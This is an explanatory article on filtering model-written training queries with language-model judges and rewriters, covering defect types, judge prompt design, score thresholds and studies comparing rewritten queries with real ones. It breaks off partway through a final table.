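# Using language-model judges to filter synthetic user queries for plausibility and consistency

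## What is a judge filter for synthetic queries, and where does it sit in training?

A judge filter is a quality check on training data for AI assistants. Developers need many examples of what users ask, and they often have a language model, the generator, write them. These model-written requests are called synthetic queries. A second model, the judge, reads each query and follows a written instruction to accept it, reject it or score it. Many pipelines also have a rewriter, which rephrases the query in everyday language, and one model often does both jobs. The queries that pass the filter form the retained set, and the assistant trained on them is the student model.

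### Why developers generate queries

Companies that run assistants have logs of what real people typed, but they seldom share these logs, which are full of private information. Even developers who release their models openly tend to keep the data behind them proprietary, as *PiKa* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2025) points out. Some logs are public. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) uses WildChat, which contains 478,498 English conversations between ChatGPT and users in 192 countries. But logs from a general chatbot are of limited use to a team whose travel assistant has no users yet.

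Coverage is also uneven. *SynthTRIPs* (Banerjee, Satish and colleagues, 2025) reports that public travel datasets often concentrate on popular cities and leave out preferences such as budget, walkability or off-peak dates. *Toucan* (Xu, Meza Soria and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar shortage of openly licensed examples in which an assistant uses software tools. In *What is the best approach for generating synthetic data?*, Husain and Shankar (2025) recommend generating queries before a product has enough traffic, or when a known failure is too rare in real data. Their guide is about test queries, but the same reasons apply to training, as does their warning that synthetic data cannot show how common a failure is among real users.

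Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, put the price of one human preference example (a conversation with two candidate answers and a label for the better one) at about $1.30, and a synthetic one at one to two cents. At every budget where they trained on both, synthetic data matched or beat human data on helpfulness. But most of the gain came within the first few hundred dollars, and they suspect that the quality of the synthetic data, not the budget, limited further improvement. For two of the three models, $13,000 of human data overtook the best synthetic result on helpfulness. Filtering is attractive because developers can afford to throw away many examples that cost only a cent or two each.

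### The pipeline, in order

The full sequence is to generate queries, rewrite them, judge them, remove duplicates, produce answers and train. Few published pipelines have exactly these six steps, and in some, judging comes before rewriting.

Husain and Shankar warn that a model simply asked for queries produces generic, repetitive ones, so developers give it varied details to work from. For *SynthTRIPs*, a dataset for both training and benchmarking travel recommenders, Banerjee, Satish and colleagues crossed 200 personas with four levels of complexity and three tiers of city popularity, which gave 2,400 combinations. They looked up each combination in a database of European cities and kept the 2,302 that matched at least one city, then had a model write the queries. This lookup removes some impossible requests before any judge sees them.

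**Rewriting.** Synthetic queries often show traces of the inputs used to generate them. One *SynthTRIPs* query asks for "European cities with low popularity for a nightlife-focused trip", but "low popularity" is a database setting that a traveller would be unlikely to mention. Models trained as assistants also tend to write tidily. Naous and colleagues measured how rarely opening messages reuse one another's words, and real users scored 94% while GPT-4o, playing a user, scored 74%. The usual remedy is to rewrite the queries in a separate step. In Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a model first proposed objectives using only the tools and contacts in a simulated user's digital life, and the tasks were then rewritten as natural user interactions.

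Xu and colleagues had one model, Kimi-K2, rate every task from 1 to 5 on six dimensions, including how realistic the scenario was, before any model attempted an answer. According to *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (2026), most frameworks discard rejected items permanently. The pipeline in *TripTailor* (2025), a travel-planning benchmark, instead regenerates a query that fits its trip plan poorly, and drops the plan if the new query also fails. In *Agent-R$^2$* (2026), which concerns office tasks built around real files, only about 4,000 of 10,000 seed documents became tasks. About 2,200 were dropped because the document described no usable workflow, and about 3,800 because suitable attachments were missing or failed verification.

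**Removing duplicates.** Generators produce many near-identical queries, and a hundred versions of one hotel question teach a model little more than one does. Real logs also need deduplication. Naous and colleagues cut their WildChat conversations from 478,498 to 384,336 by removing near-copies.

**Producing answers.** A model, usually a strong one, then answers each query, and a second round of filtering often follows. Yin and colleagues sampled several answers per query and used a reward model (a model trained to score answers) to pick the best. *MindLoom* (2026) attempts each generated reasoning question three times and drops the question from supervised training if a judge marks all three attempts wrong. Filtering answers can catch a bad query if it leads to a bad answer, but it will miss an impossible query that received a smooth reply.

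**Training.** The student model learns from what remains.

### From rules to model judges

Early filters used rules. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) started with 175 handwritten tasks and had GPT-3 generate more, showing it eight existing instructions at a time. They added a new instruction to the pool only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every instruction already there was below 0.7. ROUGE-L measures overlap by the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. They also removed instructions that were too long or too short, or that contained words such as "image" or "graph", which suggested tasks a text model could not do. From the individual examples, they removed exact copies, examples with the same input but different outputs, and examples whose output only repeated the input.

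None of these rules checks whether a query makes sense, so a request for a train that does not exist would pass them all. One author checked 200 examples by hand and found that the instruction described a valid task in 92% of them, the input suited the instruction in 79%, and the instruction, input and answer were all correct in only 54%. Training on the data still raised GPT-3's score on a benchmark of unseen tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 of an OpenAI model trained with private user data and human labels.

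A year later, *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) moved the selection to a model, which wrote instructions to match existing web documents and then picked the best examples itself. By 2025 and 2026, model judges were routine in published pipelines, while rules handled the problems they suit, such as format errors and duplicates. *FineInstructions* (2026) uses a small judge, with 3.8 billion parameters, and keeps instruction-answer pairs that score at least 4 out of 5. *Scaling LLM Knowledge Boundaries via Distribution-Optimized Synthesis* (2026) uses two judges, which both apply yes-or-no checks and then score the examples that pass, partly on the question's internal logic. Ready-made toolkits also include a judging step, and a sample configuration in *CuratorKIT* (2026) specifies a separate judge model so that the generator does not grade its own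 output leniently.

Many of these judges score the query and its answer together, so a high score may reflect a good answer more than a sound query.

### Four defects

A synthetic query can go wrong in at least four ways. Of the invented travel queries below, the first is sound and each of the others has one defect.

| Query | Sounds like a user? | Could someone need it? | Can its conditions all hold? | Does the thing exist? |
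|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cheap hotel in lisbon near the train station? getting in late friday" | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| "Kindly enumerate economical lodging establishments in Lisbon proximate to the railway station." | **no** | yes | yes | yes |
| "can you find me a hotel in vienna with an odd number of windows" | yes | **no** | yes | yes |
| "doing a three-day trip to porto, where should i stay for the five nights?" | yes | yes | **no** | yes |
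| "when does the first direct train from london to reykjavik leave on saturday?" | yes | yes | yes | **no** |

The formally worded Lisbon request lacks realism because it does not read like something a real user would type. The Vienna request lacks plausibility because it is hard to imagine anyone having that need. The Porto request lacks logical consistency because a three-day trip does not have five nights. The Reykjavik request is a non-existent request, meaning that it presupposes a product, place, feature or event that does not exist, in this case a railway in Iceland.

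These defects are independent, so a verdict on one doesn't settle the others. The Reykjavik query is impossible to fulfil even though it is fluent, and "Kindly enumerate" is easy to answer despite its clumsy wording. Detecting the defects also takes different abilities. A judge can find the Porto contradiction from the text and a little arithmetic, but it needs knowledge of Iceland, or a way to look it up, to catch the problem in the Reykjavik query. Rewriting a query to fix one defect can make another harder to notice. For example, "Kindly enumerate the departure times of the direct railway service from London to Reykjavik" is both unnatural and impossible to fulfil. Putting it into everyday language fixes only the wording, and removes the awkwardness that might have made a reader suspicious.

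Published scores often combine these questions. Yin and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the feasibility of their finished dataset on a single ten-point scale that covers feasibility, reasonable context, logical consistency and relevance to the real world. The mean was 8.98, but that doesn't show how many of the instructions contradict themselves.

A judge makes a false acceptance when it passes a defective query and a false rejection when it discards a sound one. Whether a query is defective depends partly on its purpose. Real travellers ask about trains that do not run, and an assistant should be able to tell them so. Xu and colleagues deliberately produced unanswerable queries by shuffling the descriptions of available tools so that the right tool was missing, and kept only the examples in which the assistant called no tool. The Reykjavik query could be similarly useful if paired with an answer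 that corrects it. It becomes a problem when it goes unnoticed and the answer supplies a departure time.

### How a query acts on the student model

In supervised fine-tuning, the most common use of such data, the student sees a query with a finished answer and learns to reproduce the answer. Training lowers a number, the loss, which is high when the student gives the right text a low probability. For one example, the conventional form is

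$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{j=1}^{|R|} \log p\,(r_j \mid P, r_1, \ldots, r_{j-1})$$

where $P$ is the query, $R$ the answer and $r_j$ the answer's $j$-th token, a word or piece of a word. The query stands only to the right of the bar. The student reads it as context but earns nothing for predicting it, a practice that goes by the name of loss masking. Nathan Lambert gives the reason in the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter: the model should learn to write responses, not to predict user queries. Wang and colleagues already gave the prompt a loss weight of zero in 2022, and the developers of a Japanese model family, in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), call it common to leave user messages out of the loss.

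Queries still affect a student trained this way, through the situations they cover and the answers they elicit, even though the student does not directly learn to say "Kindly enumerate". If every hotel question in the retained set is formal and complete, the student gets no practice with "cheap hotel in lisbon". If the Reykjavik query came with an invented timetable, the loss rewards the student for inventing timetables, even though the query is masked.

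Masking is a convention with exceptions, some of them accidental. According to *SFT Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used Hugging Face training library, the loss covers only the answer by default when the data comes as pairs of prompt and completion, but developers have to turn that behaviour on for data stored as whole conversations. Even with masking, an answer that quotes the query brings the query's wording into the loss.

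Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) question the convention of giving query tokens no weight. For *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, they trained 525 models with different weights on query and answer tokens. The conventional setting did not give the best average score in any of their 15 combinations of model and dataset. The best setting beat it by about 6.6% on average, with gains from under 1% to 20%. They chose that setting on the same benchmarks they report, which inflates the gain. A developer who gives the query some weight, as they advise, trains the student to produce the query's phrasing.

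In reinforcement learning, the student writes its own attempts instead of copying a finished answer. A reward scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The query sets the task, so if the query contradicts itself, no attempt can fully succeed, and the reward favours whichever failure scores highest. A scoring guide that a model derives from the task, as in the data pipeline of *Muse Glimmer 30B*, could repeat the contradiction. For example, a guide for the Porto trip might well require five nights of hotels within three days.

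User simulators are models that play the human side of a conversation, so they are trained to write the queries themselves. Naous and colleagues trained theirs on real conversations. The model received a general statement of what the user wanted, plus the conversation so far, and learned to produce the user's next message. If the conversations had been synthetic, the simulator would have been trained to imitate any unnatural phrasing that got past the filter, such as "Kindly enumerate".

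## How is the judge told to accept or reject a query?

A judge prompt lists the faults to look for and specifies the form of the verdict, such as a score from 1 to 10 or a pass/fail label. The pipeline's code then applies a rule to the verdict, often a threshold, to decide whether the query passes. Developers broadly agree on which faults to look for, but differ much more on how to score them, where to set the threshold and what to do with a query that fails.

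### One score or several

Yin and colleagues prompted a judge to score the realism of PiKa, their dataset of expert-level instructions, using five criteria: whether someone could complete the task, whether the request makes sense in practice, whether its assumptions are reasonable, whether anyone would need it, and whether it contradicts itself or demands the impossible. The judge outputs only a number. A score of 1 or 2 means the request is unrealistic, impossible or nonsensical, 5 or 6 means it has questionable assumptions or limited use, and 9 or 10 means it is realistic, feasible and useful.

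Yin and colleagues used this prompt only to describe their data. They filtered it with a separate yes-or-no check of whether each instruction was challenging, safe and informative. GPT-4o both wrote and rated the instructions. Their mean score of 8.98 is only just above the 8.77 of Magpie-Pro, an older synthetic dataset made with a Llama model, and a slight bias in GPT-4o toward its own writing could explain the gap. Two Gemini models also rated difficulty and quality, but only GPT-4o rated realism.

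A single score also doesn't show which criterion failed. The Porto query, with its five nights in a three-day trip, arguably meets four of the five criteria. Under the written scale, a judge could give it a 3 for the impossible requirement or a 7 for being practical apart from "minor issues". The criteria also don't cover wording. "Kindly enumerate economical lodging establishments" is a feasible, useful and consistent request, so it could get a 10. PiKa's instructions average about 424 characters, and one of them requests an "in-depth analysis of non-lethal whale research methods" before moving on to Japan's whaling and the International Whaling Commission. A high score for that instruction would mean only that the task is sensible, even if no user would phrase it that way.

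Scoring each quality of a query separately shows why it was rejected. For Toucan, Xu and colleagues collected six ratings for every task, each from 1 to 5: how hard it is to work out which tools the task needs, whether other tools would work, the quality of the question, the realism of the scenario, how easily someone could verify the answer, and whether the answer stays the same across times and places. Each score has a verbal label, and a 5 for realism means the scenario is "indistinguishable from real user needs". For training, they used only tasks with a 5 for both realism and question quality, and set further conditions on the answers. After sampling and rebalancing, they trained on about 119,000 examples from a dataset of 1.5 million.

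These two requirements can conflict. The top label for question quality describes a question as "Exceptionally clear, detailed, engaging, and professionally written", but few people write that way when looking for a hotel. Under these labels, "cheap hotel in lisbon near the train station? getting in late friday" would probably rate as average, because it is understandable but could be more specific, while the "Kindly enumerate" query would be more likely to get a 5. One sample task in Toucan, about updating a company policy document, scored 5 for realism and 4 for quality, and the quality score alone would have excluded it from the training subset. None of the six dimensions mentions contradictions.

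### Pass or fail

Other developers have the judge pass or fail a query on each point. In *Dual Optimal*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used this method to audit the scenarios in a dataset they built for training assistants to be candid as well as friendly. A scenario passes if it could plausibly happen, contains nothing factually impossible, and gives the user an intent that fits the context without an implausible motive. They told the judge not to penalise "unusual or creative scenarios" and to flag only those that are logically or factually broken. Without that instruction, a judge could easily reject a scenario in which a harpist needs a ground-floor room in Vienna with space for the instrument.

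Before this audit, GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, had filtered the examples, and the pipeline had discarded and regenerated the failures. Four graduate students had then reviewed the examples, including the realism of the scenarios, and passed 91.2%. In a random sample of accepted examples, a different model, GLM-5-Turbo, flagged 5.6% of scenarios as spurious, while a human auditor flagged 2.4%. The model flagged more than the person on all three items. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model is over-sensitive and trust the human figure. They may be right, but a single auditor can miss things, and the two rates do not show whether the model and the person flagged the same scenarios.

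A pass or fail on each point also lets a developer treat some faults as more serious than others. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Cookie-Bench*, screened requests for web pages on seven points for a benchmark:

- safety
- private information
- whether the request is for front-end web development at all
- clarity of intent
- whether the page could run in an ordinary browser
- dependence on outside websites or accounts
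- logical completeness, which a request fails if its constraints cannot all hold or if it refers to something missing

A query that fails on safety, privacy, running in a browser or logical completeness is rejected automatically. A query that passes all seven criteria is accepted, and any other query goes to human experts. Under this rule, the Porto query would be rejected automatically if the judge noticed the problem.

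The causes of rejection differed by source. Requests from real users failed most often because they had links to particular websites or private systems, or because they were vague, for example a single phrase with no further detail. Requests composed for the benchmark through role-play failed mainly because they drifted from the intended kind of task, and next most often because someone had expanded a simple idea too aggressively and left logical gaps. Yang and colleagues give no counts for these causes. They also describe these as causes of automatic rejection, although under their own rule vagueness, outside links and task drift should lead to expert review. Some of those requests may also have failed a stricter check.

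The vague requests this screen rejects came from real users, so they were realistic by definition. A benchmark needs requests with a determinable result, but an assistant has to handle people who type three words and expect a follow-up question. Using the same screen to filter training data would give the student model less practice at asking follow-up questions.

Some checks look for artifacts of the generation process. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) used GPT-4.1 to filter a dataset of conversations with tool-using assistants. The judge rejected any conversation in which the user's final question explicitly told the assistant to call a tool, or lacked information needed for an answer. Real users seldom name the tool they want. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) applies four pass-or-fail criteria to test items built from a database of facts, and one criterion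 requires every item to concern well-known entities. That suits a test of common knowledge, but in a travel dataset it would remove valid questions about small villages.

When a query must pass every check, wrongful rejections accumulate. If each of seven checks wrongly fails 3% of sound queries, and the errors are independent, the filter loses 19% of the sound queries. In practice the errors probably overlap, which makes the loss smaller, but each added check still rejects some sound queries that the others would pass.

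### Reasons before the verdict

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the text before it, so the score can depend on the written reasons only if they come first. An explanation written after the score cannot change it and is likely to defend it. Xu and colleagues therefore required detailed reasoning before each rating, while the PiKa prompt allows no reasoning in the output. The prompt in *Scaling LLM Knowledge Boundaries via Distribution-Optimized Synthesis*, for a pipeline called KDoS, reverses Toucan's order. The judge writes the total score, then the scores that should make up the total, and then the justifications. The order matters less for models that reason privately before they answer.

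Developers can also specify what the reasoning must contain. In *GRACE* (2026), a dataset of questions on Canadian law, the judge must work through the statute itself before reading the conclusion of the answer under review, which makes it harder for the judge to accept a well-written but wrong answer. It must also name a specific defect for any score below the maximum. This discourages vague deductions, but it makes full marks the easiest score to give, because only lower scores need a reason. A stricter prompt would require evidence for a pass too, for example by having the judge list the dates and numbers in a query before declaring them consistent.

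The prompt should also specify what the judge should do when unsure. The KDoS judges first check whether the question gives away its own answer, whether the answer is verifiable and whether it is correct. Their instructions are to flag only obvious violations, and "When uncertain, allow the question to proceed". An answer that the judge marks as "unknown" therefore passes this stage, just as a correct one does. This keeps questions about obscure facts, but it also lets through false answers that the judge cannot recognise as false.

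### Where to set the threshold

Judges tend to give high scores, which limits how well a threshold can filter queries. Most Toucan tasks received very high ratings for realism and question quality, so a threshold of 4 would remove little. The strictest threshold, 5, can't separate convincing tasks from merely acceptable ones that also scored 5. PiKa's realism scores also cluster between 8 and 10, so a threshold of 8 would probably have kept most of the data. The high scores may mean that the queries are good or that the judge is lenient, and only a comparison with human verdicts can show which.

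*DKL* (2026) compares a judge's filtering with human labels, though for question-answer pairs in a test set. Llama 3.1 70B rated each pair from 1 to 10 on accuracy, relevance, clarity and usefulness, and the pipeline dropped every pair that scored below 10. This cut one set from 425 pairs to 313 (26%) and another from 2,269 to 1,554 (32%). The filter removed about 71% of the pairs that people had identified as ill-formed. The other 29% scored 10, so no threshold on this scale could have caught them. The share of sound pairs lost depends on how many pairs were ill-formed to begin with. If 10% were, a filter that removed 30% of all pairs and 71% of the ill-formed ones would also remove about a quarter of the sound ones.

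A threshold on a total score also lets strength on one point make up for a serious fault on another. KDoS awards up to 12 points, only two of them for the question's internal logic, and keeps questions that average at least 8. An incoherent question could lose both logic points and still score 10. A second rule prevents this by dropping any question with a zero on any dimension. A question with "minor logical issues" still gets one point for logic, so it can reach 11. *LegalOne* (2026), which filters legal training examples together with their reasoning and answers, sets a higher minimum and discards an example if its overall score or any subscore is below 7 out of 10. *GRACE* removes an item if any dimension scores 2 or less, but it judges only a sample of the data and keeps everything outside that sample.

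Thresholds do not transfer well between judges. When Yin and colleagues had three models rate the difficulty of Magpie-Pro, GPT-4o's mean rating was 2.65 and Gemini-2.5-Flash's was 4.51. A developer who replaces the judge needs to set the threshold again, even if the prompt stays the same.

Judges are usually chosen by how well their scores correlate with human ratings, but this does not determine where the threshold should be. Xu and colleagues compared several models with human annotators on 50 randomly chosen examples. GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2 correlated best with the annotators, and the team chose Kimi-K2 because it was cheaper to run. Kimi-K2 was also one of the five models that had written the tasks. With only 50 examples, a measured correlation of 0.7 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.8, and if one query in twenty were defective, the sample would contain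 only two or three defective queries. Correlation is also unaffected by a constant shift in scores. A judge that gives a 5 whenever people give a 4, and a 4 whenever people give a 3, correlates perfectly with them, but a threshold of 5 would admit everything that people rated 4.

### Second judges and example queries

A second judge can catch some of the first one's mistakes. KDoS averages the scores of DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3.5. Averaging reduces random errors but not errors that both models share, and it can hide a disagreement: a 10 from one judge and a 6 from the other average 8, enough to pass. DeepSeek V3.2 also wrote the questions, so it was grading its own work. A developer could instead require both judges to accept a query, which lets fewer defects through but also rejects more sound queries.

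Yang and colleagues use their second model more sparingly, to recheck a fraction of the requests the first model accepted. Rechecking these can reveal false acceptances but not false rejections, so human experts also review a sample of accepted and rejected requests and can overrule the judge.

Examples can make a scale less ambiguous. The KDoS prompt illustrates every score for internal logic. A question about a publication year that equals a number of people plus a number of floors gets a 0, and a plain question about the Norwegian city where the speed skater Hjalmar Andersen developed his career gets a 2. But examples can also mislead. KDoS illustrates the top score for educational significance with a question that links Michigan's car industry to a soul singer's recording studio, much like the forced combinations that the logic criterion is meant to catch.

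Examples can also show the judge what the target users write. In *Self-improving data synthesis can scale embedding-model adaptation across domains and tasks* (2026), Lyu, Tang and colleagues generate training queries for search models. They typically give their system five example queries from the target task, each with a relevant document. A judge then scores trial queries from 0 to 3 on whether they fit the task, sound natural and could plausibly have been written by the intended kind of user. A score of 2 is a pass. On a finance task, this feedback showed that the trial queries summarised the source documents instead of asking what a person would want to know. A judge with only general criteria could miss that problem, because a summary can be coherent. With only five examples, though, the judge may treat their style as the only natural one, and a team without users may have no examples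 to provide.

### What happens to a query that fails

The simplest response to a rejected query is to drop it. This takes little compute, but it removes the hardest topics first because the generator fails on them most often. Regenerating the query keeps the topic in the data. The KDoS generator, for instance, has instructions to replace any question that fails its own checks and to give up after several failed attempts.

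Regenerating rejected queries gives the judge more chances to accept a bad one. If the generator always writes a contradictory query for a certain topic, and the judge wrongly accepts such queries 10% of the time, the chance that a bad query enters the data is 10% with one attempt and 27% with up to three. Telling the generator why the last attempt failed should help, because the new attempt is less likely to repeat the fault.

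If many queries fail for the same reason, it makes more sense to fix the generator's instructions. Lyu and colleagues do this on a small trial batch. Their system uses the judge's feedback to revise the instructions and then runs a new trial, with up to three attempts by default. The last version generates the whole dataset, even if it never passed. The judge doesn't check individual queries for naturalness during full production, so an occasional odd query will go through.

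Queries with a sound need but poor wording can go to the rewriter for repair. Human review suits borderline cases, but the work grows with the dataset. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* inspected every conversation that the judge had kept and ended up with 1,864. People could not review all 71 million examples that KDoS produced.

### A composite prompt for the travel queries

The following prompt combines several of these features for a travel assistant. It is an illustration, not a tested filter.

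> You will see a query that a language model wrote for a travel assistant. Make four checks. For each, write one sentence of reasoning that refers to specific words in the query, and then write pass, fail or unsure. The first check is wording. Could a traveller have typed this? Compare it with the attached real queries, and accept typos, fragments and missing details. The second check is need. Could a real person want this? Do not fail a query only because it is unusual. The third check is consistency. List every date, number, place and other condition. Can they all hold at once? The fourth check is existence. List everything that must exist for the query to make sense. Does each thing exist? Write unsure if you do not know. Do not answer the query or give an overall score.

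The pipeline's code, not the judge, decides what to do with the verdicts. For the five travel queries, the intended results are as follows.

| Query | Wording | Need | Consistency | Existence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap hotel near the station in Lisbon | pass | pass | pass | pass | keep |
| "Kindly enumerate" hotels in Lisbon | **fail** | pass | pass | pass | send to the rewriter |
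| Vienna hotel with an odd number of windows | pass | **unsure** | pass | pass | send to a person |
| Five nights on a three-day trip to Porto | pass | pass | **fail** | pass | regenerate |
| First direct train from London to Reykjavik | pass | pass | pass | **fail** | drop, or pair with an answer that corrects it |

The Vienna query is the hardest to settle with a prompt. A judge told to accept unusual needs can nearly always invent a motive, such as a superstition about even numbers, so it rejects almost nothing. Without that instruction, it may also reject the harpist's query. A person can decide a few such cases, and the prompt can include those decisions as examples.

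Catching the conflict in the Porto query depends on the judge listing the conditions. The conflict is easy to see once "three-day trip" and "five nights" are next to each other, but a judge that reads quickly may notice only a request for somewhere to stay. As with queries about trains that do not run, a developer might keep a few of these queries and pair them with answers that ask which number is right.

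For the Reykjavik query, the prompt can only make the judge look for the assumption. A judge with enough information to recognize that Iceland has no trains may still have none about a bus between two Portuguese villages. Accepting queries marked "unsure" will let invented bus routes into the training data, while rejecting them will remove queries about real villages that the judge doesn't recognize. Looking up the route in a timetable avoids both errors but adds a step for every query with an unfamiliar name.

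## How are queries rewritten into everyday phrasing, and do they then resemble real ones?

A query that fails only on wording, such as "Kindly enumerate economical lodging establishments", can go to a rewriter, which has to make it sound like something a traveller would type without changing the request. Models can make a stiff query casual, but the results are more uniform than real queries, and some change the request.

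### A rewriting loop, step by step

*RODS* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that writes practice conversations for assistants that use software tools, such as a trading account or a car's controls. A planner model first chooses a sequence of tool calls and a short story that explains them, such as a driver preparing for a trip. The pipeline runs the calls in a simulated environment to confirm that they work, then stores them as the correct answer for scoring the assistant. A model then writes a user message for each step.

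Messages written one at a time tend to read like separate descriptions of tool calls, so a rewriter receives the whole story with all the calls and rewrites every message in one pass. Its instructions are to describe what the calls do, sound like a real user and leave out function names. A judge then checks that the messages match the calls, the values fit the environment, the turns follow from one another and the wording is natural. It also checks that deliberate gaps, such as a missing detail the assistant should ask about, are still there. It must reject any conversation that contains function names, technical jargon or leftovers from the prompt such as "Step 1:".

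When the judge rejects a conversation, a classifier identifies the source of the problem. If the tool calls are wrong, the pipeline drops the conversation, because rewording can't fix them. If the problem is in a user message, another rewriter receives that message, the judge's reason and the correct calls, and has one attempt to fix it. The judge then checks the revised conversation, and a second rejection is final.

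When Fang and colleagues removed the first rewrite, the judge's acceptance rate fell from about 63% to about 12%. The trained model's score on a tool-use benchmark fell from 56.0 to 50.9, the largest drop from removing any one component. Much of that loss probably came from having fewer usable conversations. The judge is also a model, and its acceptance rates depend on coherence between turns as well as wording, so they don't show how much more natural each message became.

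One example shows both the benefit and the limits of rewriting. The original benchmark request begins "I require assistance in determining the quantity of gasoline necessary". The new conversation begins "I just checked my car's fuel gauge and it shows 7.8 liters remaining", which is much closer to speech. But two messages later the user asks "can I complete the trip with 630 miles of fuel?" The number comes from the tool call, which checks whether the car can cover 630 miles, but few drivers would phrase the question that way.

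### Rephrased, vaguer or more formal

Wasserman, Pony and colleagues (2025) rewrote queries for a different reason in *REAL-MM-RAG*, a benchmark that tests whether a search model can find the page that answers a question. A model that writes a question from a page tends to copy the page's words, so keyword matching can find the page. The researchers therefore had a model rephrase each question at three strengths. The first changes a few words, the second also changes their order, and the third restructures the whole sentence. The same model then compared each rephrased question with the original and its answer to check that the meaning had not changed.

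The search models did worse as the rephrasing got stronger. On a 100-point scale that rewards ranking the right page near the top, BM25, a keyword method, fell from 52.7 on the original questions to 27.1 on the strongest rephrasings. ColQwen, a model that searches images of pages, fell from 78.9 to 65.3. Wasserman and colleagues then rephrased about half of an existing training set, some 56,000 questions, and trained ColQwen on the result. Its score rose to 71.0 on the strongest rephrasings and to 81.6 on the original questions. Further training on the unrephrased questions made ColQwen worse, so extra training alone does not explain the gain.

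Rephrasing can therefore teach a model to recognise the same need in different words. But the three strengths describe distance from the original wording, not realism. A rewriter could turn "list cheap hotels" into "Kindly enumerate economical lodging establishments" and meet the strongest level. When five annotators rated a sample of the benchmark's queries, they judged that a real user could reasonably ask the question in 85% of their answers, compared with 44% and 35% for two older benchmarks. The pipeline had also filtered out questions that mentioned a particular figure or page, so this result cannot be attributed to rephrasing alone.

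*MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for tool-using assistants, generates precise tasks from chains of tools, then has each one rewritten to keep the goal but drop the tool names and the order of steps. The assistant has to work out which tools it needs from a set that includes more than 100 irrelevant ones. Training data written this way would give a student model practice at choosing tools, which it would not get from requests that name them.

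The rewritten tasks are casual in tone. A hiker planning a loop from Denver writes "I'm hoping you can really nerd out with me on the details", but the message runs to about 230 words and is still structured like a list of tools. Most of its requests correspond to an available tool: park alerts, visitor centres, campgrounds, events, elevation and directions. The hiker also asks about hotels within "a 20 km radius", although someone driving out of Denver would more likely think in miles.

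Other pipelines make queries more formal and self-contained. The filter in REAL-MM-RAG rejects "What is the net revenue in 2020?" as too broad but would accept the same question with IBM's name in it. A self-contained question has a definite answer, so a judge can check it without context and a developer can pair it with one stored answer. But such questions are less realistic, because someone already discussing IBM would leave the name out, and a student trained only on complete questions learns little about using earlier messages.

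Licences also limit the choice of rewriter. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4*, use only models with suitable open-source licences to build training data for their public Japanese models. They exclude OpenAI's proprietary GPT models, Claude and Llama because the terms conflict, or may conflict, with their release policy. They also reject other people's datasets if they find that such a model was used to build them. Under this rule, a single rewriting pass with Llama, which Wasserman and colleagues used for their training set, would exclude a dataset.

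### Rewritten queries next to real ones

Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *The Coverage Illusion*, compared rewritten queries with real ones. They used 1,000 real queries from the logs of the Danish National Encyclopedia and 1,000 synthetic queries that GPT-5.2 had written from the encyclopedia's articles. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, then rewrote each synthetic query twice, once as a natural question and once as a short keyword phrase.

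| | Real | GPT-5.2 originals | Rewritten as questions | Rewritten as keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length in words | 7.0 | 21.5 | 14.4 | 6.5 |
| Single-word queries | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| 16 words or more | 6.6% | 67.7% | 39.4% | 0.5% |
| Well-formed sentences | 21.0% | 65.3% | 97.5% | 38.1% |
| Contains a question mark | 29.8% | 85.5% | 98.7% | 10.6% |

Rewriting the queries as questions shortened them by a third but left them twice as long as real ones. It also made them more grammatical, which moved them further from real queries. The keyword rewrites came close to the mean length of real queries but varied less. Real users sometimes typed one word and sometimes 16 or more, but the keyword rewrites were almost never that short or that long. Mixing the two versions would not supply the missing single-word queries, since neither contains more than a handful.

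The prompts explain much of this uniformity. One specified a question mark at the end, and the other specified a length of five to ten words. A newer model would probably follow them at least as closely and produce equally uniform queries. Developers who have real query logs might do better to draw a different target length and style from them for each query.

Showing a model real queries may not be enough to make its own queries resemble them. GPT-5.2 received real queries from the encyclopedia as a guide to style, but still produced no single-word queries. However, its prompt also required each query to make sense on its own and to follow an assigned structure, such as a list or a comparison. Both requirements favour longer queries, so the experiment does not show what GPT-5.2 would do if it only had to imitate the examples.

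Queries of similar length may still suit different search methods. Hussain and Nielbo tested several methods, some of which use a language model to expand the query. Among the queries for which the choice of method mattered most, searching without expansion worked best for 47.6% of real queries, 36.7% of question rewrites and 28.4% of keyword rewrites. The keyword rewrites were therefore further from real queries on this measure than the question rewrites were, although they were closer in length.

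Synthetic queries need model-assisted search more often than real ones, but the gap is much smaller than the paper's main claim suggests. According to that claim, synthetic queries make such search look necessary for over 90% of queries, when only 27.8% of real ones need it, but the two figures measure different things. The 27.8% is the share of real queries for which the best unassisted method found no documents. That method found documents for at least 62% of the queries in every synthetic set, so by the same standard no more than 38% of any set needed model assistance.

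People also tend to type short phrases into an encyclopedia's search box, and they probably write more to a chat assistant. The real queries came from logs and the synthetic ones from articles, so differences in topic may explain part of the gap. A developer who wants a target for the rewriter needs figures from their own product.

### How often paraphrases sound wrong to people

Counts of words and question marks cannot show whether a sentence sounds odd. Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Say It Another Way*, had people check 4,452 paraphrases by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1. The texts were short scenes from a test of social bias, such as a family looking for a roommate, and not user queries. Each paraphrase had to make one kind of change, and it failed if it broke the instructions, sounded unnatural or changed the meaning. The paper gives the overall failure rate and the share of failures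 due to each fault. Multiplying them gives these approximate shares of all paraphrases, with GPT-4o first and DeepSeek second:

| Kind of change | Unnatural | Changed meaning |
|---|---|---|
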